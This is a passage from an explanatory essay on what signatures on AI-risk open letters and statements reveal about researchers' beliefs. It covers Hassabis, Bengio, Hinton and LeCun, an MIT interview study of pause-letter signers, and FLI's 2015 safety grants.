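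These are objections to a policy, and Hassabis could hold them and still be very worried about AI. He said he would have liked the extinction statement to mention AI's benefits too, but he signed it because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk. He thought nobody knew the probability of catastrophe, only that it was "nonzero". So he publicly held claim 3, but his signature doesn't show that he held claim 4.

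Others refused to sign the pause letter for different reasons, and one of them was among the most frightened people in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little, because he wanted governments to shut down the most advanced AI development indefinitely. Bill Gates, who had worried publicly about superintelligence in 2015, didn't think asking one group to pause would solve anything, but he signed the extinction statement. Hinton told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public while he still worked at Google.

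Some people may also have refused because they misunderstood the request. The Future of Life Institute clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* that it wasn't proposing a ban on all AI research or on systems already in use. Russell complained about the same misreading in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

When a letter demands a policy, not signing it can be weak evidence about a researcher's beliefs. Suppose that half of 1,000 researchers believe AI could cause extinction. Most of these believers think a pause is unworkable, so only 25 percent of them sign a letter demanding one, along with 5 percent of the other researchers. That leaves 375 believers and 475 others who didn't sign, so learning that a researcher didn't sign should lower the estimated probability of belief only from 50 percent to 44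 percent.

Suppose the same people see a statement without the demand. If 60 percent of the believers sign it and the others sign at the same rate as before, only 30 percent of the non-signers would be believers. LeCun's absence from the extinction statement is therefore better evidence of what he thought than Hassabis's absence from the pause letter. The superintelligence statement contains an even stronger demand than the pause letter, so a missing name there would be very weak evidence of what that person believed.

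### Why people signed the pause letter

People also sign letters whose main demand they reject. The most direct evidence of this comes from Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who studied the pause letter. FLI had personally asked hundreds of researchers and industry figures to sign it weeks before it came out. In the spring of 2023, the students wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers from MIT, who were more likely to open a message from someone at their own university. They asked each person for a half-hour conversation and offered a questionnaire to those who didn't have time. About a quarter of those they contacted contributed, and 21 agreed to talk.

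Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". They signed because they thought the letter would be useful in other ways. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference by themselves. Several people mainly wanted the public to pay attention.

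Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he signed because he expected the main signatories to give it some public impact. If some of the later signers in 2015 reasoned as he did, the list grew partly because of who was already on it.

A few of the contributors shared FLI's main worry. James Koppel, who trained software engineers, argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. His argument comes close to claim 5 and doesn't require claim 4. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, probably expressed a more common view among them when he said that you weigh a document like this and sign if "on average the sentiment is aligned" with your own.

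In their shorter account for Communications of the ACM, the students wrote that many of the interviewees were not "primarily concerned about AI's existential risks". Wired, as quoted by MIT News, went a little further and reported that relatively few were worried about a looming threat to humanity. But people who worry most about something else can still worry about extinction. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, spoke to the students in late April about propagandists using AI to manipulate politics. Phillip Isola of MIT told them in May that he was most worried about weapons. Both also signed the extinction statement, Barto in time for its release on 30 May.

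The students admitted to "unabashed sampling bias" and didn't count how many people gave each reason, so the study can't show what proportion of signers disagreed with the letter. It does show that even experts whom FLI had approached personally could sign for reasons that nobody would guess from the text, and that asking people for their main reason doesn't reveal everything they believe. Both problems apply to the 2015 letter, and nobody seems to have interviewed its signers in this way soon after they signed.

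### How Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Bengio explained his signature on the pause letter soon after its release. In *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" in AI. He said he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and that his opinion on these topics had changed.

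A year before that was the spring of 2022, more than seven years after he signed FLI's first letter, so his reason for asking for a pause can't have been a settled conviction from 2015. He had shown some interest in the subject before 2023. In about 2016 he said that people ought to be discussing the consequences of AI, and the year after he signed the Asilomar principles. Most likely, he thought for some years that the danger deserved study but was too remote to justify stopping anything.

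Hinton described a similar change when he left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. If he held that opinion when he signed the 2015 letter, he expected such machines in about 2045 at the earliest. This fits claim 2 and would make early safety research sensible. His account is only about timing, so it doesn't show how dangerous he then thought the machines would be.

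Hinton and Bengio were describing their own past opinions, and people often remember their old beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. That mistake would have led the two men to recall having been worried for years. They recalled the opposite, so it probably didn't distort their accounts much. But someone who has changed his mind may also be tempted to exaggerate how unconcerned he used to be, because a change of mind makes a better story and a more persuasive warning than having always been worried.

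Bengio's account is safer to rely on than Hinton's because he was recalling only the previous year, while Hinton was looking back over a much longer period. Bengio's recollection also matches his complaints about fear-mongering in early 2015. Neither claimed to have signed the 2015 letter out of fear, although by 2023 such a claim would have made them look far-sighted. If another signer makes that claim today, an interview from 2015 would be better evidence than the signer's memory.

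### LeCun and the others since 2023

In early 2015 LeCun sounded much like Bengio, and both men signed the Asilomar principles two years later. LeCun's name appeared briefly on the 2023 pause letter, but he denied having signed it and his name was removed, as readers noted in the forum thread *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that he didn't sign the extinction statement either, while Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, were at the top of the list of signatories.

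LeCun's refusal to sign may have had something to do with his employer, Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, but the Center for AI Safety noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had. Critics suspected the companies whose heads signed of using talk of extinction to make their products seem more powerful than they were, so a commercial motive is possible on both sides. But LeCun had given his opinion in interviews long before the statement existed.

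Hassabis said that the extinction statement would have been unnecessary if people like LeCun hadn't been telling everyone there was nothing to worry about. According to Hassabis, LeCun was sure that a safe way to build AI existed and concluded that people would build it that way. Hassabis agreed that a safe way existed but didn't see how the conclusion followed, since nobody yet knew what that way was, and half the world might build AI the wrong way even if LeCun found the right one. This is an opponent's summary and may be unfair. If it is roughly accurate, LeCun's opinion had changed the least since 2015 among the three leaders of deep learning.

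Nobody could have predicted from the 2015 signatures, or even from the interviews, that Bengio would eventually ask for a prohibition and LeCun wouldn't sign a sentence about extinction. Bengio's beliefs later changed in a way that LeCun's didn't, perhaps because of the speed of progress in language models. Both men saw that progress, so they must have interpreted it differently.

The people who did sign the extinction statement have also drawn different conclusions from it. Russell, Hinton and Bengio all supported the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Bengio said that new AI systems should be "fundamentally incapable of harming people". BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* mentions that he has also founded the organisation LawZero. Hassabis,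 who still runs Google DeepMind, calls himself a "cautious optimist". He suspects that the risk is significant but expects things to go well if people have enough time to do the work properly.

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This letter is better evidence than the 2015 letter in one respect, because its signers came from a few companies with a known number of staff, so readers can estimate what share of them signed.

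### Grants and careers

Signing a letter takes about a minute, but a grant application can take weeks, so applying for one of FLI's 2015 grants was a more demanding way to show interest in the subject. Only about one in eight of the nearly 300 applications succeeded. If the 37 winning teams shared FLI's planned 6 million dollars and Open Philanthropy's 1.2 million, the average grant was a little under 200,000 dollars.

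The number of applications shows that many researchers were willing to do this work and let colleagues know about it, which is good evidence for claim 1, that the research was worthwhile. It is weaker evidence of fear, because applicants also stood to gain a lot of money. A professor who thought a machine takeover was absurd could still have wanted $200,000 to make planning software more reliable.

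The grant winners included several signers of the letter. Russell had a project on giving machines the right values, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI had one on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant for work on systems that explain their decisions.

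Fallenstein's project clearly belongs in the long-term half of the priorities document and Roff's in the short-term half, but many other projects are harder to classify. Research on inferring what people want from what they do, for example, might improve a household robot within a few years or help to control a superintelligence much later. Any count of long-term and short-term grants would depend a good deal on how the counter classified such projects, and would mostly reflect what FLI and its reviewers preferred. The topics of all 300 applications would be a better guide to what researchers wanted to study.

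Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. Hinton gave up his at Google before he began to warn the public, but not until eight years after the letter. In the meantime, many of the signers in industry kept building more capable AI. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, Suleyman led the start-up Inflection AI, and Hassabis and Legg stayed at DeepMind.

A career in AI development, like a signature on the 2015 letter, reveals little about whether a person feared catastrophe. Someone who fears it may still build AI, because they think others will build dangerous machines anyway and want to get there first and be more careful. Someone who isn't worried at all would build the same machines. Critics have argued that people who really expected a catastrophe wouldn't develop AI, but the letter had endorsed further work on capability.
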